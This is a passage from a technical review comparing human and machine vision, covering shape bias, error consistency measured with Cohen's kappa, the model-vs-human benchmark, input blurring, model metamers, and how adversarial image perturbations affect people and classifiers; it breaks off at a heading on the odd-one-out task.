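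A model may still represent the cue that its answer doesn't reflect. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the later layers of an ImageNet network contain more shape information than its answers reflect. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the image encoder in vision-language models represents both cues, but the language model then puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7 percent of cases. A texture answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a shape-based concept, because the preference for texture may arise only when the model chooses an answer.

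Gavrikov and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current ones. Evidence from 2026 addresses related questions. Using REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found a consistent preference for shape in several sizes of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, where the cue-conflict test gave mixed results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used its own small cue-conflict set and reports that adding language guidance to the training of image classifiers shifted their answers markedly from texture towards shape. This result is consistent with CLIP's similarity to people in the cue-removal test, and it suggests that captions encourage the use of shape during training as well as through the prompt.

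*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests language against vision rather than texture against shape. The experimenters gave models a picture and a sentence with slightly different values for the same quantity, then used the answers to estimate how much weight the models gave each cue. Based on how accurately each model read each cue alone, the ideal weight for the picture was between 0.15 and 0.54. The actual weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, so at least one model nearly ignored the picture. A sentence in the prompt can evidently act as a competing cue, so a shape-or-texture test should keep hints about the object out of the question.

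## Comparing errors image by image

Shape bias and the width of the recognition channel each summarize an observer's responses to a whole set of pictures in one number. Two observers can match on every such number and still fail on different pictures. If a person and a network each misname 20 of the same 100 animals, they may have failed on the same 20 or on two sets with no overlap. Failing on the same 20 would be some evidence that they rely on similar information. Checking this requires people's and models' answers to the same images, and a score that discounts overlap due to chance.

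### The model-vs-human benchmark

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) released the most widely used data of this kind, the model-vs-human benchmark, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Five of its 17 experiments each use one kind of altered picture: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures redone in the style of a painting, and the cue-conflict pictures. The other twelve each apply a distortion such as blur, noise, low contrast or rotation, most at several strengths.

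Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. Each picture spanned 3 degrees of visual angle and appeared for 200 milliseconds before a burst of noise replaced it. The person then chose one of 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues kept the exposure short to limit feedback within the brain, because most of the networks pass an image through their layers only once. The human answers therefore reflect what people recognize at a glance, while a network always receives the complete file.

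In an earlier version of twelve of these experiments, different people saw different pictures, which is enough to measure accuracy but not to compare errors. In the new version, everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures. Each experiment typically had only four to six participants, but each participant did many trials at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen.

### Correcting for chance

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures error consistency with Cohen's κ, a statistic for agreement beyond chance:

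$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share to expect if their errors were independent, given their accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. Suppose a person and a network classify the same 200 images:

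| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 125 | 35 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 25 |

The person is right on 160 images, an accuracy of 0.8, and the network on 140, an accuracy of 0.7. They agree on 125 + 25 = 150 images, so *p*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.75. With independent errors, the agreement would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = \frac{0.13}{0.38} \approx 0.34$$

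The two observers agreed on three-quarters of the images, mostly because both were right most of the time. Their shared failures are more informative: they failed together on 25 images, compared with the 12 expected by chance. κ is 1 when two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

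*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that the numerator of κ is twice the covariance between the two records of right and wrong answers. When researchers average over several people, κ therefore measures whether a model does worse on the images that people find harder.

The benchmark computes κ separately for each person and each strength of distortion, then averages over people, strengths and experiments. Pooling the images would inflate the score. Suppose a person and a network each correctly name 95 percent of the images in an easy half and 35 percent in a hard half, with independent errors within each half. κ is 0 for either half alone but 0.40 for the whole set, only because both observers do badly on the hard half.

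κ also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a distorted cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore adds misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. The two measures can come apart. With strongly reduced contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they could name but seldom gave the same wrong answer. For a question about concepts, the wrong answers are probably more informative, because they show which categories an observer treats as neighbours.

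### Why unequal accuracy limits κ

If one observer is right on 95 percent of the images and the other on 70 percent, they must disagree on at least 25 percent. Agreement is greatest when the better observer gets every image right that the weaker one does. They are then both right on 70 percent of the images and both wrong on 5 percent, so *p*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, and

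$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{0.75 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.07}{0.32} \approx 0.22$$

This pair agrees on as many images as the pair in the first example, but its κ can't exceed 0.22, even though the weaker observer gets every image wrong that the better one does. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this affects many of the benchmark's comparisons. People are closer to one another in accuracy than they are to the models, so κ would tend to be higher between people than between people and models, even if models used the same information as people.

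Klein and colleagues also interpret κ using a hypothetical network that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and otherwise succeeds or fails at random. If the network and the person are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. This also holds for models of any accuracy if people get exactly half the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend such images for comparing several models. Differences in accuracy still limit κ, however, because a model with 95 percent accuracy can have copied at most a tenth of the results of a person with 50 percent accuracy.

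A model can exceed the average κ between people, although researchers often call that average a ceiling. If two people each fail on 20 of 100 images, and ten of those images are the same for both, the κ between them is about 0.38. A model that fails only on the ten shared images has a κ of about 0.62 with each person, because it makes none of the errors that only one of them makes. A model that scores above the human average may therefore only be closer to the typical person than most individuals are. In a test of visual grouping, *More Accurate, Less Human* compared ten people with one another and found that κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across the 45 pairs, with an average of 0.49.

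### How noisy the measure is

With a few hundred images, κ is imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw the same number of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recompute κ, and do this many times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. For the 200 images in the first example, the interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.48. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.28 to 0.41.

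Each condition in model-vs-human has between 160 and 640 images. Averaging over many conditions makes the final score more stable, but when Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. The broad order was more stable. Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues reported 88 percent, which is the difference between the two shares.) The gap between people and models also remained.

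For new experiments, they advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy near 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. When accuracy is close to perfect, one observer may make no errors in a small sample, which makes κ 0 and biases the estimate downwards.

Brain-Score, an online platform that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human answers. It also includes recordings of neural activity, so a developer can check whether a network that makes human-like errors also predicts brain responses. For behaviour, it divides a model's κ by the κ between people. Klein and colleagues estimated intervals for the top 30 models and found that a CLIP model led, but any of the top ten could be second.

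A model's Brain-Score result may also differ from its model-vs-human result because Brain-Score standardizes every input to 8 degrees of visual angle. Wolff and colleagues note that it pads these pictures with a grey border to reach that size, which shrinks the picture itself. If a model takes inputs 224 pixels wide, a 3-degree picture would be only 84 pixels wide.

### What the errors showed

By 2021, the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy in most of the 17 experiments, but Geirhos and colleagues still found a substantial gap in error consistency. In five experiments (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict and blur), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. In the other twelve, models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models were no more human-like.

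The limit on κ could produce much of this split by itself. The highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy gets closer to human accuracy, so it is higher for more accurate models where models are behind people, and lower for them where models are ahead. The twelve experiments are therefore poor evidence that robust models use different information from people. Reporting each κ next to the highest value that the two accuracies allow would help to separate the two explanations.

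The models' errors matched one another's much more than they matched people's. On the sketches, networks with very different designs and training methods failed on many of the same pictures. Two networks of the same design trained on different pictures made less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures, so the training pictures seem to matter more than the design. Some networks trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP (400 million), made more human-like errors. But a large training set was not enough on its own, since Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people yet had a poor κ.

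*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* re-analyses these data according to how hard people found each distortion. In 11 of 65 conditions, people were not reliably better than chance, so comparing errors there tells us little. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortions, but less human-like errors under severe ones. Models trained on both pictures and text did well in both ranges. Researchers who claim that one network fails more like people than another therefore need to report how hard the pictures were.

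Newer tests still show large differences. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures for models trained on web-scale data, reports κ between people and models from 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a correlation of 0.81 between Claude-Opus-4.6's successes and the share of people who succeeded on each item. The correlation was only 0.53 for SigLIP, an image-and-text model that was more accurate than people.

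### Generative training or a small input?

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three image generators on the same benchmark. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, the researchers added noise to it and had the model restore it using the description "a bad photo of a cat", then repeated this for each of the other categories. They chose the category whose restored picture was closest to the original.

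Imagen had a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest any model had reached, and a shape bias of 99 percent. Jaini and colleagues suspected that training with noise was a crucial factor, because noise hides fine texture and might push a network towards shape. To test this, they trained a standard ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. When they also added noise to the test pictures, its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 percent. But its κ fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43, so the experiment gives a possible cause of Imagen's shape bias but not of its human-like errors. Jaini and colleagues warned that the models they compared also differed in size, training data, language encoder and input resolution.

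Wolff and colleagues followed up on input resolution. Imagen's classifier receives pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture removes its fine detail, much as a low-pass filter does. They took an OpenCLIP model, which has no generative training, shrank the test pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. This alone raised its κ above Imagen's. Blurring the pictures worked even better:

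| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

σ is the spread of the Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours within a few pixels. The blur roughly halves the gap between models and people that remained after Imagen. It also raised κ and shape bias in almost every other model Wolff and colleagues tried, although too much blur lowered κ again. People in these comparisons saw the unblurred pictures.

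This shows that a small input is enough to produce Imagen's level of error consistency. Results from the other generators suggest, but don't prove, that Imagen would lose its advantage with a larger input. Stable Diffusion received pictures 512 pixels wide and had a κ of 0.26, while Parti, a different kind of generator, received pictures 256 pixels wide and had a κ of 0.23. These values are no better than those of CLIP models.

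Small inputs can't fully explain the strong shape bias of generators, because Stable Diffusion and Parti scored 93 and 92 percent despite their larger inputs. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) varied the training goal while keeping the architecture and data fixed. The networks learned partly to name a picture's category and partly to judge how probable the picture is, in different proportions. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures, whereas κ peaked at an intermediate mixture and stayed below Imagen's. Generative training can evidently make a network rely more on shape, but the best explanation for Imagen's record κ is still its input.

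Chang Ortega and colleagues also put the κ between people at about 0.39, compared with 0.43 in Wolff and colleagues' table. With the lower figure, the blurred model would nearly match people, so anyone who says how much of the gap remains should also give the human value they used.

### How strong the evidence for filtering is

Wolff and colleagues also searched for the best possible filter. They had a program adjust how much of each frequency reached OpenCLIP to make its right and wrong answers match people's. The result was a low-pass filter with a κ of 0.38. The program fitted 12,544 numbers to fewer than 12,000 pictures, though the researchers forced the filter to be smooth and sparse to reduce overfitting. They used all of the pictures both to fit the filter and to score it, so nobody knows how well it would do on new ones. Even when scored on the pictures it was fitted to, it barely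 beat a simple blur.

The blur has a milder form of the same problem, because Wolff and colleagues found the best σ by trying several values on the benchmark. With only one number fitted to thousands of pictures, overfitting is much less likely, but a new set of pictures would still be a better test.

A filter based on human contrast sensitivity avoids most of this problem. Wolff and colleagues adapted a published formula for the human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) to an exposure of 200 milliseconds, then weakened each frequency in the pictures according to the curve. Without tuning to the benchmark's answers, they got a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur. They conclude that blurring works because it approximates what reaches the visual cortex during a brief glimpse.

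The number supports part of this account, but the blur does not match the CSF closely. On a scale where the curve's peak is 1, the weighted error of the plotted Gaussian filters is roughly 0.46 to 0.51. The CSF also weakens very low frequencies, which a blur leaves unchanged. Since the two filters give almost the same κ, the benefit probably comes from removing fine detail, which both filters do. Contrast constancy is another reason for caution, because a curve for barely visible stripes is a poor description of how clearly visible pictures look.

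### The trade-off with accuracy

The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. This drop alone doesn't seem to explain why the model's errors became more like people's, even though unequal accuracy limits κ. By a rough calculation from the overall accuracies, κ would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.24 if the model had lost those six points by failing at random on images it used to get right. It rose to 0.37 instead, so the images the model now failed on must have been largely ones that people also found hard.

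Still, no model can have both perfect accuracy and human-like errors. Wolff and colleagues used the human answers to calculate, for each number of correct answers, which images a model should get right to have the highest average κ with the people tested. The highest κ overall was 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. As accuracy approaches 1, the highest possible κ falls to 0, because a model without errors can't share any with people.

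Developers therefore have to decide whether a model should make the same errors as people. A model of human vision should fail where people fail, but a system that reads road signs in fog should not. A low κ for the road-sign system could simply mean that it is better than people, so the developer would need to look at the errors it still makes.

The filtering experiments did not change OpenCLIP's internal settings, so what it had learned about cats and bottles stayed the same. Yet after the images were blurred, the agreement between its errors and people's moved well over half of the way from its original level to the human average. Part of the mismatch between this model and people therefore came from the input. People saw each image briefly through the optics of the eye, while the model received every pixel. A researcher who had seen only the original κ of 0.28 might have attributed the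 whole mismatch to the model's concepts.

### Why does removing the human band help?

This result is hard to square with critical band masking, in which noise disrupted people's recognition of objects mainly at 28 and 56 cycles per image. The following calculation, which comes from neither study, shows the conflict. A Gaussian blur of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a grating with *f* cycles across a 224-pixel image by

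$$T(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 (f/224)^2}$$

For σ = 2.5 and *f* = 28, the exponent is −2π² × 6.25 × 0.125², or about −1.93, so 15 percent of the amplitude gets through. The other bands work out as follows:

| Cycles per image | Amplitude remaining |
|---|---|
| 7 | 89% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 28 | 15% |
| 40 (centre of the human channel) | 2% |
| 56 | 0.04% |

The blur that makes OpenCLIP's errors most like people's thus removes nearly all of the band where noise disrupts people most. If people in the model-vs-human experiments had relied on that band, removing it should have made the model's errors less like theirs.

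Viewing time could explain the conflict. Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time, so they could move their eyes and study fine detail, while the benchmark allowed 200 milliseconds. Human sensitivity shifts towards lower frequencies at short exposures, and Wolff and colleagues cite evidence that people process coarse structure first. The blur halves amplitude at about 17 cycles per image, so the human channel would have to move down by roughly one and a quarter octaves to be centred there. Neither study measured the channel at short exposures. Another useful test would be to filter OpenCLIP's input with the CSF for long viewing. If that raised κ just as much, the short exposure could not be why filtering works.

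Image size probably explains much less. The benchmark's pictures spanned 3 degrees, while Subramanian and colleagues did not fix the size of theirs. The rate found for letters was a third of an octave per doubling in size. At that rate, a shift of one and a quarter octaves would require pictures about 13 times as wide as the benchmark's, or around 40 degrees, which is implausible for a 224-pixel picture in a web browser.

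The difference in method could also matter, since masking and filtering can indicate different bands even in the same people. The model is also sensitive to frequencies well above the human channel. Removing these could make its errors more human-like even if the blur also removes some detail that people use. The learned filter is weak evidence against this explanation, since the program could have kept the band from 28 to 56 cycles but kept mostly lower frequencies. However, the program penalized every frequency it kept, so it may have dropped the band because the benefit was smaller than the penalty.

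Viewing time and method are both still plausible explanations, and both may well contribute. The most direct test would be to show people the blurred pictures for 200 milliseconds. If they named as many pictures as before and failed on the same ones, they can't have needed the band from 28 to 56 cycles in a brief glimpse. If they did much worse, the blur must have removed detail they were using, and the model's more human-like errors would need another explanation. Repeating the masking experiment with the same people at both exposure times would show whether the channel shifts with viewing time.

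## Generating images that people and models judge differently

Every picture in the model-vs-human benchmark has a distortion that someone chose in advance, such as blur, rotation or a texture taken from another image. A fixed test set can reveal only the differences its designers thought of. An experimenter can find others by having a program search for images on which a person and a network disagree.

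Attackers find adversarial perturbations by searching for image changes that a network responds to and people don't notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which a change alters what the picture shows but the network's answer stays the same. Generating model metamers is a general way to look for what a network is insensitive to. These images produce nearly the same internal response in a model as a given natural image. The name comes from research on human colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

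### Making a model metamer

A toy network receives four pixels. Its first layer averages the left pair and the right pair, and its second layer subtracts the left average from the right. Pixels of 10, 30, 50 and 70 give averages of 20 and 60, and a difference of 40. Pixels of 20, 20, 90 and 30 give the same averages, so they are a metamer of the original at both layers. Pixels of 0, 0, 40 and 40 also give a difference of 40, but from different averages, so they are a metamer only at the second layer. Later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer discards, so the set of metamers can grow with depth but can't shrink.

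In a real network, nobody can work out metamers by hand. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated them as follows:

1. Give the network a photograph and record *A*, the responses of all the units in a chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise, which favours no category.
3. Record the new image's responses in the same layer, *A*′, and compute the mismatch:

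$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

4. Adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, without changing the network, and repeat. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 such steps for each image.
5. Keep the image only if its responses match the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired pictures match each other, and if the network puts both in the same category.
6. Ask people what the image shows.

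They did this for 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. People saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognize a metamer from having seen the original. People correctly categorized roughly 89 percent or more of the unaltered photographs, compared with the 6 percent expected from guessing.

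Feather and colleagues asked people what category a metamer belonged to, not whether it looked the same as its photograph. This tests only whether the network has kept the information people need for the same task. A network that only has to name objects can reasonably discard the colour of a wall behind a cat, even though people would notice if that colour changed.

### Recognition falls with depth

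Feather and colleagues tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large collections of pictures. People recognized metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. In all ten networks, recognition declined through the layers and nearly reached chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers to them had no reliable pattern. Networks that learn without category labels gave similar results, as did networks that recognize spoken words.

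Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised shape bias in ResNet-50, did not make the metamers easier to recognize. A network's accuracy on the model-vs-human pictures also didn't predict how recognizable its metamers were (the correlation was −0.17 and not significant). The search therefore found a difference between networks that the fixed test set did not reveal.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to people in every vision network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognized metamers from late layers less well than photographs. Robustness doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since its correlation with recognizability across 25 adversarially trained networks was only 0.31 and not significant. Adversarial training also widens the recognition channel, so it can make a network more like people on one measure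 and less like them on another.

Reducing aliasing also helped. Many networks shrink their internal maps by keeping only every second value. A row of 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, and the same stripes shifted by one position become 0, 0. This turns fine stripes into a uniform bright or dark area, which is an example of aliasing. Low-pass filtering the row first gives about 0.5 throughout, wherever the stripes fall. Feather and colleagues built such filtering into AlexNet itself, whereas OpenCLIP's blur was applied to its input. People recognized metamers from the filtered network's middle layers much more often, but those from its last layers barely more often. Another version of AlexNet, with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex, was just as robust to adversarial perturbations as the filtered version, but its metamers were much harder to recognize.

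Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Most of these networks, like people, failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers, how well people recognized a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognizable therefore seems peculiar to one trained network, rather than a general difference between people and networks. Adversarial training probably removes some of these peculiarities, since it made metamers more recognizable to other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation, because images generated to match late layers of several networks at once looked natural and were recognizable.

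### How much the search itself matters

A layer has a vast number of metamers. The search returns only a few, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them evenly. They left out any preference for natural-looking images because such a preference could hide what the network ignores. Adding a preference for smoothness improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did.

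Other choices about the search can change the result far more. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) adds a term to the search that makes any network appear to share almost no invariances with people, and recommends comparing networks without added terms. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a search that needs no gradients to find images that standard networks treat as equivalent. Other networks recognized these images far more often than late-layer metamers, although the images differed more from the original photographs than the metamers did.

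An unrecognizable metamer proves that a network confuses at least one very strange image with a photograph, but not that it confuses most such images. Rankings of networks tested with the same search are more reliable than any single recognition rate. A high rate also isn't enough to make a network a good model of human vision. A program that copied its input would get a perfect rate, because its only metamer would be the photograph itself.

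### Predictive features that people overlook

People tend to see an adversarial perturbation as meaningless noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations can instead change cues that really do predict the category. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label *y* is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when

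$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

and it is robust when it stays useful after the worst small change *δ* that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose ear shape and a faint pattern in the fur both have a usefulness of 0.6. If a small change to the picture can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness can fall only to 0.5, so it is robust. If the same change can shift the fur feature by 1, its usefulness can fall to −0.4, and it then indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both predict the label equally well in unaltered pictures.

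To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until a standard network put it in a different category, then gave the picture that category as its label. To a person, the new training set looks like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary ones with correct labels:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (%) |
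|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. The bottom row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will label real dogs as cats and score poorly on the test. But the networks scored far above chance, so the perturbations must have contained information about real cats.

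Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all perturbations work this way. They cite perturbations that another researcher designed to avoid such features, and new networks could not learn from these. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) adds that the features are useful mainly to networks with the same kind of training goal. For example, perturbations made with a network that learned from labels hardly transfer to one that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. If so, the features are more like facts that one style of learning picks up than overlooked facts about cats that any good learner would find.

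Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues connects this account to metamers. They adjusted one training picture until it produced the same response in a late layer of a standard network as a second picture did. They then gave it the second picture's label, although it still tended to look like the first. New networks trained on such images, including some with other designs, learned to classify ordinary pictures well. So an image can carry information about a category that other networks can learn, even if people don't recognize the category in it. This is consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that networks rarely recognize one another's late metamers, because networks can learn a signal from thousands of training pictures even if it is too weak to determine their answer for a single image.

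### Do people respond to the same perturbations?

If these features carry real information, people might respond to them too, but more weakly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs, some with adversarial perturbations, for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked, for example, whether each was of a cat or a dog. The perturbations could change a pixel by up to 32 of its 255 brightness levels, which is visible but generally doesn't change what a person with unlimited time would answer. People made more errors with these perturbations than with a control, in which each perturbation was turned upside down before being added to the picture. When the picture showed something other than the two animals, such as an aeroplane, people tended to choose whichever animal the perturbation favoured.

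Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the upside-down control. Their experiment has the same group sizes as Elsayed and colleagues', so it probably uses the same data and shouldn't count as a replication. The paper's later experiments are new. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph with no time limit. For example, both might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked to pick the more cat-like omelette, people chose the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, and their choices shifted when the question was about trucks.

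This effect is real but very small in people. With changes of at most two brightness levels, people chose in the predicted direction on 52 percent of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3 percent, about 18 times as far from the 50 percent expected by chance. An experimenter would need roughly 2,400 independent answers for the 95 percent confidence interval around 52 percent to exclude 50 percent. Across Veerabadran and colleagues' three experiments with paired pictures, the correlation between people's and a network's bias on individual images was only 0.13 to 0.29, so the network's bias poorly predicted which pictures would sway people.

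Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found much stronger agreement, but they mostly used a different kind of image. Many were abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled "bagel". People who had to choose between the network's label and a random one picked the network's 74 percent of the time. When people chose from 48 labels, 88 percent of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

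That last figure overstates how often people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that people counted as agreeing if they matched the network on two of the 48 images. Average agreement was 10 percent, compared with 2 percent by chance. They also ran a new experiment in which the wrong labels fitted the pattern's colour or form. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5 percent, barely above the chance level of 25. People in the earlier experiment had probably used rough resemblance to rule out bad labels, rather than recognizing the objects the network named.

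Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people's judgments far more than those made with standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had people sort pictures into nine kinds of animal after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. At the largest perturbation size they focused on, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real picture of the target animal.

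These changes were small compared with the usual difference between two photographs, but visible. Spread evenly over the picture, the largest would alter each colour value by about 20 of 255 levels. The results fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that a tiny change can reverse, so changing its answer requires altering features that people also use.

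### Lost information and different categories

An unrecognizable metamer shows that a network has discarded information that people use to name the object. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) concludes that the final category scores also contain only a small fraction of the information people use to tell the classes apart. This loss does not by itself show that the network has a different concept of a cat. A standard classifier usually has no "none of these" option, so it has to put every image into one of its categories. If it labels a patch of noise "cat", we learn little about how it separates cats from dogs.

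People may also keep information that they ignore when naming things. A person can call a cat a cat whatever its pose and still remember the pose. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains might store both an object's identity and its pose, but separately. In that case, metamers would mainly reveal differences in how much information a system keeps. Researchers can't run the same search on people because they don't have comparable access to the brain's internal responses. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses people's answers to guide the search for metamers.

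Human responses to perturbations also give only limited evidence about concepts, because observers who weigh details differently can still share a category. An experimenter testing whether people and a model have different concepts needs images that people can classify consistently but that the model puts in another category.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, come closest to this. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained classifiers put in different categories, such as lion and golden retriever. Each picture contained an object-like form. Ten people chose between the two categories for each picture. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched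 the majority choice of the other people who judged the same picture about 86 percent of the time.

The two classifiers being compared always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average score over all four classifiers has to be close to 50 percent. A single classifier could still have scored well above that if others scored below it. Reznik and colleagues' simulations show that one with human-like judgments would have reached about 86 percent. The scores near 50 percent therefore mean that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, not that adversarially trained classifiers in general agree with people no more often than chance.

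Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers, which had no role in making the pictures, give a better estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Classifiers with higher robustness scores did not reliably agree with people more often. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs, since the search selected pictures that similar classifiers disagreed about. It still shows that these classifiers and people place the boundary between some familiar categories differently.

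Adversarial training might move some of a model's category boundaries away from people's. Closing the gap in a letter C turns it into an O, but a network that has learned to ignore small changes may still label it "C". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 40 people judged images with changes meant to alter the correct label. Where people agreed that the label had changed, the more robust models tended to match their judgment less often.

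Small perturbations can still mislead current vision-language models. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports changing what such models take an image to show by shifting pixel values at most 4 of 255 levels. Reznik and colleagues' method could help to answer the separate question of whether these models' categories also differ from people's. Making a metamer requires access to a model's internal layers, which companies rarely give. Reznik and colleagues' search needs only the model's score for each category, so an experimenter could run it on any commercial model that reports those scores.

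## Comparing concepts through similarity judgments

Reznik and colleagues tested where people and classifiers draw the boundaries between categories, but not how they relate the categories to one another. Two observers could label every photograph of a cat or a lynx identically even if one judges lynxes to be more like cats and the other judges them to be more like spotted cushions. To detect this difference, an experimenter has to ask which things are alike.

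### The odd-one-out task

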